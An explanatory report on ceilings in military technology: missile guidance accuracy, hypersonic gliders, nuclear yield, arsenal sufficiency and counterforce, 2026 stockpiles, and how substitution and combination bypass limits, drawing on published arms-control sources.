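Most long-range missiles use inertial guidance. Gyroscopes keep track of direction, accelerometers measure each change in speed, and a computer adds up the changes to work out where the missile is and when to shut down its engines. The warhead then usually falls without further correction, so small errors grow. On a 10,000-kilometre flight, a speed error of one metre per second at shutdown moves the point of impact by about 6 kilometres. To keep the miss below 100 metres, the guidance system must control a speed of about 7 kilometres per second to within 1.7 centimetres per second.

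The Atlas engineers compared two guidance systems at a range of 10,200 kilometres. One relied on a ground station that tracked the missile by radio, and the other was fully inertial. Their CEPs, and those of later missiles, were as follows:

| Missile | Entered service | CEP (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas, radio guidance | 1959 | 815 (guidance errors only) |
| Atlas, inertial guidance | 1961 | 2,315 (guidance errors only) |
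| Minuteman II | mid-1960s | 480 |
| Minuteman III | 1970 | 100–200 (as of 2013, after upgrades) |
| Peacekeeper | 1986 | 100 |
| Trident II | 1990 | 91 |

The Minuteman II figure is from *Minuteman missile*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, and the Peacekeeper figure is from Weapons and Warfare, so neither is firm. The figures for the Minuteman III and the Trident II are from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Governments keep the exact values secret and estimate them from test flights. American tests run from California to the Pacific rather than over the Arctic, where the Earth's gravity differs slightly. Still, inertial guidance clearly improved, becoming about 25 times more accurate in thirty years.

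Whether CEP has a floor depends on what the warhead can do after the engines stop. In 1960 the Atlas engineers estimated the errors that guidance could neither predict nor correct at about half a nautical mile (930 metres). These errors came from winds during re-entry, imperfect knowledge of the Earth's shape and gravity, and uncertainty in engine cutoff. The total error of a Trident II is now about a tenth of that, because geographers and satellite operators mapped the Earth's gravity more precisely and designers gave warheads slender shapes that pass through the lower atmosphere quickly and so drift less in the wind. Much of the apparent floor reflected the engineering of the time, as did the limits that experts had predicted for lithography.

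A missile that corrects its course near the target can be more accurate than one that falls freely. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies gives a CEP of 30 to 90 metres for an American air-launched cruise missile that compares the ground below with a stored map. The Pershing II, a shorter-range ballistic missile that the United States deployed in 1983, used radar to make the same comparison during its descent and had a CEP of about 30 metres. A CEP near 100 metres is therefore an engineering ceiling on accuracy only for warheads that fall freely. For nuclear weapons, accuracy also has a usefulness ceiling, because once the CEP is small enough, the explosion will destroy the target wherever within the CEP the warhead lands.

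### Whether institutions or physics made missiles accurate

In *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie traces improvements in accuracy to a network of engineers, laboratories, firms and armed services, along with the strategies and testing practices that made greater accuracy seem worth pursuing. He argues that these improvements were neither a natural product of technical change, as a table of falling CEPs might suggest, nor just a response by rational governments to a military need.

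The Atlas is good evidence for his argument. In 1951 the US Air Force wanted a CEP of 1,500 feet, or about 460 metres. In 1954 government advisers recommended relaxing the requirement to at least two nautical miles, or 3,700 metres, because the coming hydrogen bomb would be powerful enough to make up for the larger miss. The Air Force then moved the Atlas from radio to inertial guidance, even though the inertial system had nearly three times the error at a range of 10,200 kilometres. It accepted the larger error because an enemy could jam or destroy the ground station that radio guidance needed.

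Interest in accuracy grew again when planners wanted to destroy missiles in hardened underground silos, against which accuracy matters more than explosive power. The US Navy had accepted lower accuracy in the Polaris missile, which mainly threatened cities, but sought much better accuracy in the Trident II. Airlines, which also used inertial navigation, largely settled for a drift of about one nautical mile per hour of flight. That was accurate enough to find an airport, so they preferred to spend money on reliability.

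Engineers even disagreed about what physics allowed. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Guide for reading MacKenzie* describes the "problem of the vertical" as having gone from a physical impossibility to a technical difficulty. An inertial navigation system must track which way is down, but a plumb line in an accelerating vehicle swings away from the vertical, and no instrument in a sealed box can distinguish gravity from acceleration. Some physicists of the 1940s concluded that accurate inertial navigation could not work. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT got round this by making gyroscopes and accelerometers behave like a pendulum as long as the Earth's radius. Such a pendulum would take 84 minutes to swing back and forth, and would keep pointing at the Earth's centre however its support moved.

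The reply to MacKenzie is that physics still limited the accuracy these institutions could get. In 1951 the Air Force asked for a missile accurate to 460 metres, but in 1960 the Atlas's guidance errors alone were about two to five times that. Lobbying could not change the fact that a velocity error of one metre per second makes a missile miss by 6 kilometres. Each improvement required better instruments, some of which took a decade or more to develop.

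MacKenzie can accept all of this, because his claim is mainly about why anyone paid for the instruments. Institutions decided how much effort to put into improving accuracy and when to stop, while physics and engineering determined how much that effort achieved. Published CEPs have barely changed since 1990, but the Cold War ended at about that time, so the plateau may reflect lost interest as much as a technical ceiling.

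### Hypersonic glide vehicles

The newest long-range missiles carry hypersonic glide vehicles. A rocket launches the glider much as it would a ballistic warhead. The glider then drops back into the upper atmosphere, pulls up and glides without power towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound, or about one mile per second. An ICBM's warhead travels at more than four miles per second, although supporters often describe gliders as a leap in speed. The Congressional Research Service points out that gliders differ from ballistic warheads mainly in being able to change course after they leave the rocket.

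Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, compared the two on the same rocket over intercontinental distances. They based their glider on the HTV-2, an American test vehicle. An important figure for any glider is its lift-to-drag ratio, the lift that keeps it up divided by the drag that slows it. Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, had estimated a ratio of 2.6 from the HTV-2's test flights, compared with nearly 20 for an airliner.

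In Tracy and Wright's model, the glider begins its glide 10.1 minutes after launch, at a height of 49 kilometres and a speed of 6.1 kilometres per second. From then on, drag slows it continuously. If its lift always just holds it up, the furthest it can glide is approximately:

glide range = (lift-to-drag ratio) × (R ÷ 2) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − v² ÷ gR))

where v is its speed at the start of the glide. For these values the formula gives about 7,500 kilometres, which matches Acton's estimate and is close to the 7,630 kilometres from the detailed model. A glider that starts at 6 kilometres per second has lost half its speed after 6,000 kilometres.

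A ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory therefore arrives sooner than the glider. The glider arrives only modestly sooner than a missile on the ordinary arc, which climbs more than 1,000 kilometres into space. The glider is also usually slower than a ballistic warhead in the last seconds before impact, when short-range defences would try to hit it.

Heat limits the glider too. The heating at its nose rises with the cube of its speed and the square root of the air's density, so doubling the speed in the same air multiplies the heating by about eight. At 5.4 kilometres per second and a height of 60 kilometres, Tracy and Wright calculate temperatures of roughly 1,040 to 1,680°C along the top of the glider, far more than the SR-71's titanium could stand. A ballistic warhead also gets very hot, but only briefly during re-entry, while a glider must withstand the heat for many minutes. The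 glider can't avoid the heat by flying much higher, because the air there is too thin to hold it up.

The same heat makes a glider visible to satellites that detect infrared light. Tracy and Wright estimate that the older American warning satellites could see a glider that starts its glide at 6 kilometres per second for the first 19 minutes, or about three-quarters of its maximum range. Newer ones could see it almost throughout. American officials have been less confident. Sayler (2024), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, quotes a former Pentagon research chief who said that hypersonic targets are 10 to 20 times dimmer than what the United States normally tracks from high orbit. Both claims can be true, because a glider can be much dimmer than a rocket's exhaust and still be bright enough to detect. But detecting a glider is easier than tracking it precisely enough to shoot it down. The Earth's curve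 hides it from ground radars until it is within a few hundred kilometres.

The model has weaknesses. Both HTV-2 flights, the last in 2011, ended early, and Breaking Defense asked whether the vehicle was a good guide to newer gliders. Tracy and Wright accept that a better design would change their results significantly. Doubling the lift-to-drag ratio would double the maximum glide range, by the formula above, but would save only about a minute and a half over a 5,000-kilometre glide.

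Tracy and Wright use MacKenzie's ideas to explain why exaggerated claims about speed lasted. The Pentagon needed support from Congress, and a revolutionary weapon attracts money more easily than a modest improvement. This explanation is harder to test than their flight model. Tracy also worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, when the study appeared.

Manoeuvring makes a glider's path hard for defenders to predict, so its value depends on the defences the glider faces. Vladimir Putin said in 2018 that Russia had developed gliders in response to the American withdrawal from a treaty limiting missile defences. To turn, a glider must roll and use part of its lift sideways, so it sinks into thicker air and loses speed sooner. *Hypersonic Weapons* (Wright and Tracy, 2023) finds that a glider has to keep up its speed to evade the best defences that work inside the atmosphere.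 The United States has also tested ballistic warheads that manoeuvre during re-entry, so a state that only wants to evade defences near the target may not need a glider.

In December 2019, Russia announced its first two missiles carrying the Avangard, a nuclear-armed glider. The older missile that carries it can hold six ordinary warheads but reportedly only one Avangard. China has deployed the DF-17, which carries a glider and has a range of about 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres. American gliders carry no nuclear warhead, so they need greater accuracy, which makes them harder to develop.

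The US Army's Dark Eagle gliders have a range of about 2,800 kilometres. The Army planned to have its first battery of them ready in 2023. In October 2025 the general in charge of the programme expected the battery to have all eight missiles by December, although inspectors were still finding defects during assembly, according to Military Times' *US Army’s first hypersonic battery to be fully equipped by December* (2025). Freedom Bunker's *Army Declares Dark Eagle Hypersonic Battery “Ready To Go”* (2026) reported that he declared the battery "fully fielded" only in November 2026.

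The Army plans to spend more than $10 billion on 48 missiles and their ground equipment, according to GAO figures cited in Freedom Bunker. At the reported price of about $15 million each, the missiles would cost only about $720 million, so the total probably covers much else, perhaps including development. GAO also found that the factory, which also makes the Navy's version, could produce at most six or seven missiles a year. At that rate, building the Army's 48 would take about seven or eight years, even if the factory built none for the Navy.

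## Nuclear weapons: explosive power and the point of enough

In the 1950s, American planners could accept a missile that missed its target by kilometres because it would carry a hydrogen bomb. Engineers made these bombs more powerful for a few years, then began making less powerful ones. The W76, a warhead on today's American submarines, has about one five-hundredth of the power of the largest bomb ever exploded.

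A weapon's yield is the energy its explosion releases, stated as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton is a million. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons.

### No known limit on total yield

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb also gets energy from fusion, the joining of light atoms, and nobody has found a physical ceiling on how powerful one can be. In 1949, before anyone had made a hydrogen bomb, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi advised the US government against building one, warning that there was "no inherent limit" to its destructive power.

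*In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012), a history of the largest bomb designs, reports that American scientists in 1944 already expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 100 megatons. The largest American test, in 1954, reached 15 megatons. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb over Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, that would have yielded 100 megatons in its full-power version.

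In 1954 Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, proposed a 10,000-megaton weapon, some 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Wellerstein estimates that it could have set the whole of France on fire. Rabi, who by then chaired the government's scientific advisory committee, called the idea an advertising stunt. One of his colleagues worried that the bomb would contaminate the Earth, and another asked how much of the laboratory's effort it was taking up. None of the recorded objections was that physics ruled it out. But nobody built the weapon, so nobody has shown that it would have worked.

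### Yield per kilogram

A bomb also has to reach its target, so designers cared about yield per kilogram. Wellerstein (2013) collected published yields and weights in *Kilotons per kilogram* to track this ratio over time. The table gives some of his examples.

| Weapon | Yield | Weight (kg) | Kilotons per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima bomb, 1945 | 15 kilotons | 4,400 | 0.003 |
| Nagasaki bomb, 1945 | 20 kilotons | 4,700 | 0.004 |
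| Soviet bomb of 1961, at full power | 100 megatons | 27,000 | 3.7 |
| American estimate of 1961, never built | 100 megatons | 13,600 | 7.4 |
| American estimate of 1962, never built | 50 megatons | 4,500 | 11 |
| W76 submarine warhead, 1978 | 100 kilotons | 164 | 0.6 |

The highest ratio anyone is known to have achieved is about 6, according to a 1987 *Scientific American* article by Theodore Taylor, a former weapon designer. Only a handful of weapons came close, and the best American one was the Mk-41, a 25-megaton bomb of the early 1960s. The ratio had risen well over a thousandfold in about fifteen years, and it has not risen since.

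Taylor thought that 6 kilotons per kilogram of weapon was probably close to the practical limit. Complete fission would release 17 kilotons per kilogram of fuel and complete fusion 50, but a weapon blows itself apart before all of its fuel has reacted, and much of its weight isn't fuel. Outsiders cannot check this expert judgement because the designs are secret. It also conflicts with official American estimates from 1961 and 1962, which put 7 and even 11 within reach. Those estimates were forecasts by people who hoped to build the weapons, and the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere left them no practical way to try. The record of 6 is therefore reasonably firm, but it is less certain that weapons could not go higher. A limit near 6 would be set by engineering, since the physical limit is much higher.

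This ratio also plateaued for the simpler reason that designers stopped trying to raise it. Wellerstein finds that the best ratios came from weapons with enormous yields, and that the weapons in today's American stockpile have ratios between 0.1 and 3. The W76 reaches only a tenth of Taylor's maximum. From 1962 onwards, designers instead wanted a yield of a few hundred kilotons in a package light enough for one missile to carry several. The plateau is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling.

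The ratio does limit what a state can deliver. At 6 kilotons per kilogram, the 5,000-pound payload of an Atlas could have yielded at most about 14 megatons. Teller's bomb would have weighed some 1,700 tonnes, about fourteen times as much as a fully fuelled Atlas.

### Why bigger stopped being better

The energy of a blast spreads through a volume of air. To push a blast of given strength out to twice the distance, a bomb has to fill eight times the volume, so it needs about eight times the energy. The radius of destruction therefore grows with the cube root of the yield. Area grows with the square of the radius, which gives:

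area destroyed ∝ yield^(2/3)

If a 1-megaton weapon destroys one unit of area, a 10-megaton weapon destroys 10^(2/3), or about 4.6 units. Ten 1-megaton weapons have the same total yield but destroy 10 units if the destroyed areas don't overlap. Dividing that yield among a hundred 100-kiloton weapons raises the total to 21.5 units.

The cube-root rule applies to blast. At least in clear air, the range of the fireball's heat grows faster with yield than the cube root, so large weapons lose less efficiency at setting fires than at causing blast damage.

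The comparison also holds total yield constant, but a missile can carry only so much weight, and small warheads yield less per kilogram. Ten W76s weigh 1,640 kilograms, yield 1 megaton in total and destroy about 2.2 units of area. A single warhead of the same weight, at the 3 kilotons per kilogram of the best weapons in today's American stockpile, would yield 4.9 megatons and destroy 2.9 units, about a third more.

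A large warhead destroys a single area, but targets are scattered. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985) estimated that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys about 50 square kilometres by blast and fire. By the two-thirds rule, 10 megatons would destroy about 1,100 square kilometres and 50 megatons about 3,150, which is twice the area of Greater London. Even around a very large city, most of such a circle would be countryside. Ten smaller warheads can hit ten cities or military bases, and a defender has to stop all of them.

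Some of the people who designed the weapons saw this early. In 1954 Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, told Rabi's committee that the top of the range was more or less complete. If the United States could routinely make 3-megaton warheads that were easy to deliver, he asked, what else did it need? Figures that the US Department of Energy declassified in 1994 support his view. The combined yield of the American stockpile peaked in 1960 at about 20,500 megatons, then fell steeply, although the number of warheads kept rising for several more years.

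Other countries have moved in the same direction. China's only multi-megaton missile warheads, of 4.5 megatons each, are on six old DF-5A missiles, according to *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pentagon thinks China is now probably pursuing weapons of less than 10 kilotons.

Yield is thus at a usefulness ceiling, which, like other such ceilings, depends on the task. The United States has recently produced two new versions of the B61 bomb. Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces* that the B61-12 has a guided tail, so it can do its job with a lower yield and less fallout. In 2025 the United States completed the first B61-13, which has a higher yield and is meant for "certain harder and large-area military targets".

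### The sufficiency argument

If a single warhead can be powerful enough, perhaps an arsenal can be too. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, tried to calculate how large the US arsenal had to be. His test was assured destruction, the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after a well-planned Soviet surprise attack. This required what strategists call a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack.

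US officials had to decide how much destruction would be enough to deter a Soviet attack. They settled on 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and 50 per cent of Soviet industry, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The note quotes two of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's analysts, who described the standard as a "judgment" by McNamara that the president and Congress had accepted.

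To compare weapons of different sizes, the analysts counted in equivalent megatons:

equivalent megatons = number of warheads × (yield in megatons)^(2/3)

A 100-kiloton warhead counts as 0.215 equivalent megatons and a 10-megaton warhead as 4.6, in proportion to the area each would destroy. The two analysts, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, then estimated what different numbers of delivered warheads would do to the Soviet Union of 1972. The State Department reports the results for 100 and 200 equivalent megatons, and the results for larger totals come from the 1971 book in which Enthoven and Smith published the calculation.

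| Equivalent megatons delivered | Soviet population killed (%) | Soviet industry destroyed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 59 |
| 200 | 21 | 72 |
| 400 | 30 | 76 |
| 800 | 39 | 77 |

The first 100 equivalent megatons would kill about 37 million people and destroy more than half of Soviet industry. Going from 400 to 800 would raise the share of industry destroyed by only one percentage point. The added damage shrinks because an attacker would strike the largest cities first, so each further warhead would fall on a smaller town. Deaths would keep rising for longer because people are more spread out than factories.

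By this calculation, 200 equivalent megatons met the standard. Writers usually associate McNamara with a figure of 400, which left a margin and lay well past the bend in the curve. According to this argument, a state that adds warheads beyond that point makes the destruction more thorough but an attack on itself no less likely. In 1985, Feiveson and colleagues used the same curve to argue that the superpowers could manage with far smaller arsenals of 100-kiloton warheads. They calculated that such arsenals would still have enough warheads to aim several at every American and Soviet city of more than 50,000 people.

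Critics have attacked the inference from damage to deterrence. Payne, in *How Much is Enough?*, writes of "misplaced confidence" in calculating what deterrence requires from the number of weapons needed to threaten a chosen list of targets. The calculation does assume that a government about to start a war would weigh its losses as McNamara's officials did, and the curve doesn't show that losing 25 per cent of the population would deter Soviet leaders when losing 15 per cent would not. The curve's more limited finding, that extra warheads soon stopped adding much damage to cities and industry, is harder to dispute, and it holds whatever level of damage deterrence required.

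McNamara planned for a US force of far more than 400 warheads. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* for the 1968 budget recommended keeping 1,000 Minuteman missiles and building up to 31 submarines armed with the new Poseidon missile. The Poseidons and 400 of the Minutemen would each carry several warheads that could strike separate targets.

The table counts only delivered warheads, which explains part of the difference. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy 60 per cent of a force, and a fifth of what survived would then break down or fail to get past the defences. To deliver 400 warheads, a state would need to own 400 ÷ (0.4 × 0.8), or 1,250. If the attacker could destroy 80 per cent, the state would need 2,500. Even if the amount of damage that is enough is fixed, the number of weapons needed to guarantee it depends on how many the opponent can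 destroy first.

### The counterforce objection

The objection is stronger still when a state targets its opponent's weapons, a strategy known as counterforce, rather than cities and industry. Leitenberg (2026), in a history of American counterforce weapons, accepts that it is relatively easy to set a level of damage that would deter any government from war, because planners can match their weapons to a stable number of fixed and vulnerable targets, such as cities. Counterforce planners had no such stable number, because the Soviet Union built hundreds of new missiles.

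Scientific American's *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks* describes how planners would assign two of the most accurate warheads available to each missile silo, in case one fails. Each warhead has to explode within a few hundred metres of the silo. Breaking Defense reported that China had finished or nearly finished about 350 new silos by January 2025. At two warheads per silo, the United States would need about 700 warheads to target them, which is more than China possesses and about 40 per cent of the current deployed American arsenal.

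If two states each size their arsenal by the number of missiles the other has, they may never reach a stopping point. Suppose every missile carries one warhead, and each state wants two warheads for every missile the other has. Each state then needs twice as many missiles as the other, which is impossible unless both have none.

Missiles that carry several warheads remove the contradiction but create a different problem. If each side has 100 missiles with ten warheads apiece, either can aim two warheads at each of the other's silos by firing just 20 missiles. Both sides then have enough to attack, but only if they fire first, and it is dangerous for two governments to believe that in a crisis.

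### How accuracy reopened the competition

A warhead's chance of destroying a silo depends on its yield and accuracy. Let r be the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the silo. By the earlier formula for circular error probable (CEP), the chance that a working warhead lands within r of the silo depends only on (r ÷ CEP)².

Because r grows with the cube root of the yield, r² grows with yield^(2/3). For a silo of given strength, the chance therefore depends on a single quantity, which analysts often call lethality:

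lethality = yield^(2/3) ÷ CEP²

Halving a missile's CEP multiplies its lethality by four, the same gain as multiplying its yield by eight. Making a missile ten times more accurate increases its lethality as much as multiplying its yield by a thousand.

Suppose a warhead can destroy a silo if it lands within 200 metres. With the 480-metre CEP reported for the Minuteman II, it would probably land too far away, and the table shows that extra yield would help little.

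| Warhead | Chance of destroying the silo (%) |
|---|---|
| CEP 480 metres | 11 |
| CEP 480 metres, yield doubled | 17 |
| CEP 240 metres, original yield | 38 |
| CEP 100 metres, original yield | 94 |

The Trident II's CEP is about 25 times smaller than the guidance error of the inertially guided Atlas. By the formula, a 100-kiloton warhead on a Trident II threatens a silo as much as a roughly 1,600-megaton warhead on that Atlas would have. Even at Taylor's maximum yield-to-weight ratio, the larger warhead would weigh more than twice as much as the entire fueled Atlas.

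The usefulness ceiling on yield still held for attacks on cities. Against silos, designers could make weapons more useful by improving their accuracy, and the opponent could respond by strengthening its silos, building more of them or moving its missiles. Once an attack has a 94 per cent chance of destroying a particular silo, accuracy has reached its usefulness ceiling against that silo, but there is no such ceiling on the number of silos to target.

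Defenders of sufficiency reply that accuracy doesn't help against targets that can't be found. As long as both sides keep missile submarines hidden at sea, neither can disarm the other, and a state that destroys every silo will still suffer unbearable retaliation. In a secret letter of January 1967, quoted in Perkovich's *No Losers*, President Johnson made a related point to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. If both countries made major increases in their forces, Johnson wrote, they would incur "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security of our own peoples".

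This reply is strong while the submarines stay hidden, but it makes sufficiency depend on their evading detection. Better sensors, or AI that makes better use of them, could change that. A government may also want to destroy some of the opponent's missiles to reduce the number that would hit its own cities, even if it can't reach them all. Such a government will always have a use for more warheads. There is therefore a point of enough for retaliation, although it shifts with the threat, but no fixed one for counterforce.

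### Stockpiles at their peak and in 2026

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Perkovich puts the highest American total at about 31,000 and the highest Soviet total at about 40,000. Voronoi dates the American peak to the late 1960s, when McNamara's officials were calculating that a few hundred delivered warheads would be enough.

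Those peaks are strong evidence against sufficiency as a description of what the superpowers did. They fit the counterforce account better, although many of the warheads were short-range weapons for use on the battlefield or at sea, which had little to do with attacking silos. Bunk's *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation* argues that momentum drove the build-up from the start and that hardly anyone asked how much was enough. The totals alone don't show whether the arsenals grew because the list of targets did or because of this momentum.

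By January 2026 about 12,187 warheads remained, 83 per cent fewer than at the peak. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, available for use, and that the rest were retired and waiting to be dismantled.

| State | Warheads in military stockpile, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 |
| United States | 3,700 |
| China | 620 |
| France | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 225 |
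| India | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 |
| Israel | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 |

Most of the fall since 1986 happened in the 1990s, when the Cold War had just ended and each side had less reason to fear the other. That is closer to a loss of interest than to a ceiling set by sufficiency. The remaining arsenals are still substantial. If all of the roughly 1,770 deployed American warheads yielded just 100 kilotons each, they would amount to about 380 equivalent megatons, close to McNamara's 400. The real total is higher, since many of them are more powerful.

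The smaller arsenals are the best evidence that a country can have enough nuclear weapons. Britain and France have had them for more than sixty years and have never tried to match the superpowers. China, which first tested a bomb in 1964, still had only a little over 200 warheads in 2020. Cost surely kept these numbers down too, but by 2020 China could have afforded many more. Even these states have not settled on a permanent number. Britain raised its upper limit from 225 warheads to 260 in 2021, and The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World* reports that France announced an expansion in 2026.

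China's arsenal then tripled in about four years. The Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030 but says production slowed in 2024. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China added only about 20 warheads in 2025, but reaching 1,000 by the start of 2030 would take about 95 a year. Kristensen and colleagues can't match even the current total to the forces they can observe without assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos.

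Forecasts of China's arsenal have been wrong in both directions. In 1984 American military intelligence expected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it expected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon eventually announced. More recent forecasts have been too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the Pentagon has a poor record of assessing the arsenal's growth. He quotes the general then in charge of American nuclear forces, who said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate". Schneider's institute, of which Payne was president, generally favours larger American forces.

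According to Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’*, President Trump said in November 2026 that China would catch up with the United States within ten years. The day before, he, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin had agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. To match the current American stockpile within ten years, China would have to add about 300 warheads a year, about fifteen times as many as it added in 2025.

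Analysts disagree about why China is building up its arsenal. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes China's strategy as assured retaliation, and thinks China may only want to be sure it can survive a first strike and strike back. Perkovich also lists surviving an American attack as one of China's reasons. On this reading, China still believes in a point of enough, but has raised its estimate because American weapons and sensors have improved. The new silos fit this explanation even if many are empty, since an attacker who can't tell which ones hold missiles has to use two warheads on each. Senior American officers have suggested instead that China wants to match or surpass the United States. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the build-up will produce parity, because even the Pentagon's highest past projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, is less than half of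 the present American stockpile.

With 1,000 warheads, China could aim two at each of the United States' 400 or so missiles in silos and have 200 left, or it could hold the whole force back to retaliate with whatever survived an attack. The accuracy of its missiles, and whether it keeps warheads mounted on them in peacetime, would be better evidence of its aims than the number of warheads. At present, China stores nearly all of its warheads separately from its missiles.

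## How ceilings are bypassed, and how well they have been forecast

Once extra yield stopped being useful, designers made warheads more dangerous by improving their accuracy. Many ceilings lose their importance this way, as states get the result they wanted by other means while the old measure stays flat. A forecaster who studies one technology at a time can be right about every ceiling and still miss the gain in military capability.

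### Substitution

In substitution, a different technology takes over the job of one that has reached its ceiling, as aircraft did with heavy naval guns. The guns of the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, the largest on any warship, could fire about 42 kilometres. A shell took about a minute and a half to travel that far, which gave a moving ship time to turn away. Historians know of no battleship that hit a moving enemy from much more than 24 kilometres, so extra range would have added little. Carrier aircraft could attack from several hundred kilometres away and steer until the last moment. In April 1945 American carrier aircraft sank the *Yamato* before it came within gun range of the American fleet. Heavy guns remained useful against targets on land, which American battleships shelled as late as 1991.

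Chemical explosives had also come close to a ceiling on energy per kilogram. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, weight for weight. The best nuclear weapons were 4,500 times as effective as TNT by 1945 and about 5 million times by 1960, because they drew their energy from the atomic nucleus, which stores far more of it than chemical bonds do. Chemical explosives have improved little since the 1940s. O'Hanlon reports that researchers are seeking gains of perhaps several per cent in measures such as the speed at which the explosion travels through the material.

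Nuclear weapons only partly replaced chemical explosives, which armies still use in shells and bombs. Guidance improved those weapons more than better explosives could, because an accurate bomb needs less explosive to destroy the same target.

Engineers can also get around a ceiling by changing another part of the system. In the 1990s many people hoped for much cheaper rockets. O'Hanlon found in 2018 that these had not arrived, but engineers had meanwhile made satellites much smaller. An operator who needed simple images of the Earth could therefore launch a working satellite for less money on the same rocket. Something similar may be happening with tanks. Most of the armour in use dates from the late twentieth century, and much of the newer work goes into systems that destroy incoming missiles before they hit.

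### Combination

Mature technologies can produce something new when engineers combine them with one that is still advancing. The Predator, the best-known American drone of the years after 2001, had a small piston engine and a top speed of about 135 miles per hour, roughly the airspeed record of 1913. But it could circle over one place for most of a day and send back video by satellite, and it had no pilot aboard to be killed if it was shot down. Cheap, light computers and sensors made this possible.

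Other military technologies have improved in the same way. Mortar shells can now steer themselves with satellite navigation, and some missile interceptors manoeuvre well enough to hit an incoming warhead directly. Satellite radars have become much better at picking out moving vehicles, which O'Hanlon attributes largely to better algorithms.

Combining technologies can seem to produce sudden results even when each part improves slowly. A small drone needs an autopilot, a camera, a radio and a power source that together weigh no more than it can lift. Each of these parts can get a few per cent lighter every year without affecting warfare until their total weight falls below that limit.

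### Measure and countermeasure

A ceiling on one quantity rarely ends a contest over a relative measure such as stealth. A radar pulse weakens with the square of the distance on its way to the aircraft, and the echo weakens again on its way back. For a given radar design, this gives:

detection range ∝ (radar power × radar cross-section)^(1/4)

An aircraft's radar cross-section measures how strongly it reflects radar pulses back. If designers reduce it by a factor of 10,000, a radar that could detect the aircraft at 400 kilometres can detect it only within 40. The defender would need 10,000 times the power to recover the lost range, which is impractical. Defenders therefore try other methods, such as heat sensors or radar with longer wavelengths, against which a stealthy shape works less well. Aircraft designers respond with materials that heat up less.

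Cyberattack and defence change even faster. A flaw in an opponent's software may be very useful, but only until the opponent repairs it. Performance can even decline. A retired American general told O'Hanlon that the army often did not know where its supplies were in the 1991 war against Iraq, and that it did much better in 2003. He said it might do much worse in a future war, because an enemy could attack the computers that now track supplies. In 2017 a Pentagon advisory board found almost no major American weapon whose computer systems it could confidently vouch for.

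These contests can stall, however, if one side's tools reach a physical ceiling and the other's do not. Seawater forces submarine hunters to rely mainly on sonar, which has improved slowly. O'Hanlon notes that leading active sonars, which send out a pulse and listen for the echo, often still have a range of less than ten kilometres. The US Navy chose one such sonar for its Littoral Combat Ship, and its maker first deployed the technology in the early 1990s and calls it "very mature". This is partly why submarines have kept their advantage.

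### How often progress jumps

Substitution and combination can both cause a sudden jump in a measure that has long been flat. The research group AI Impacts tried to determine how often this happens in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), to help judge whether AI might advance abruptly.

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of sudden progress, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They then looked for measures with a usable historical record, worked out how fast each had been rising, and compared every new record with that rate. They expressed the size of a jump in years:

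jump = (new record − last record) ÷ previous progress per year − years since the last record

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years. When progress had been exponential, the researchers compared percentage growth instead. They called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. They also called a jump robust if they judged that the new record was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

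A study of 38 trends in 21 areas found that 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of the large, robust jumps, including the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first intercontinental missile. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition errors from 2010 to 2012, had a jump of ten years or more, although the image recognition record is very short.

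The share of trends with a large robust jump, 32 per cent, is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers picked cases that they expected to contain jumps. Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate also makes the same advance look larger when earlier progress was slower. A gain of 200 units counts as 100 years of progress at 2 units a year, but only ten years at 20 units a year.

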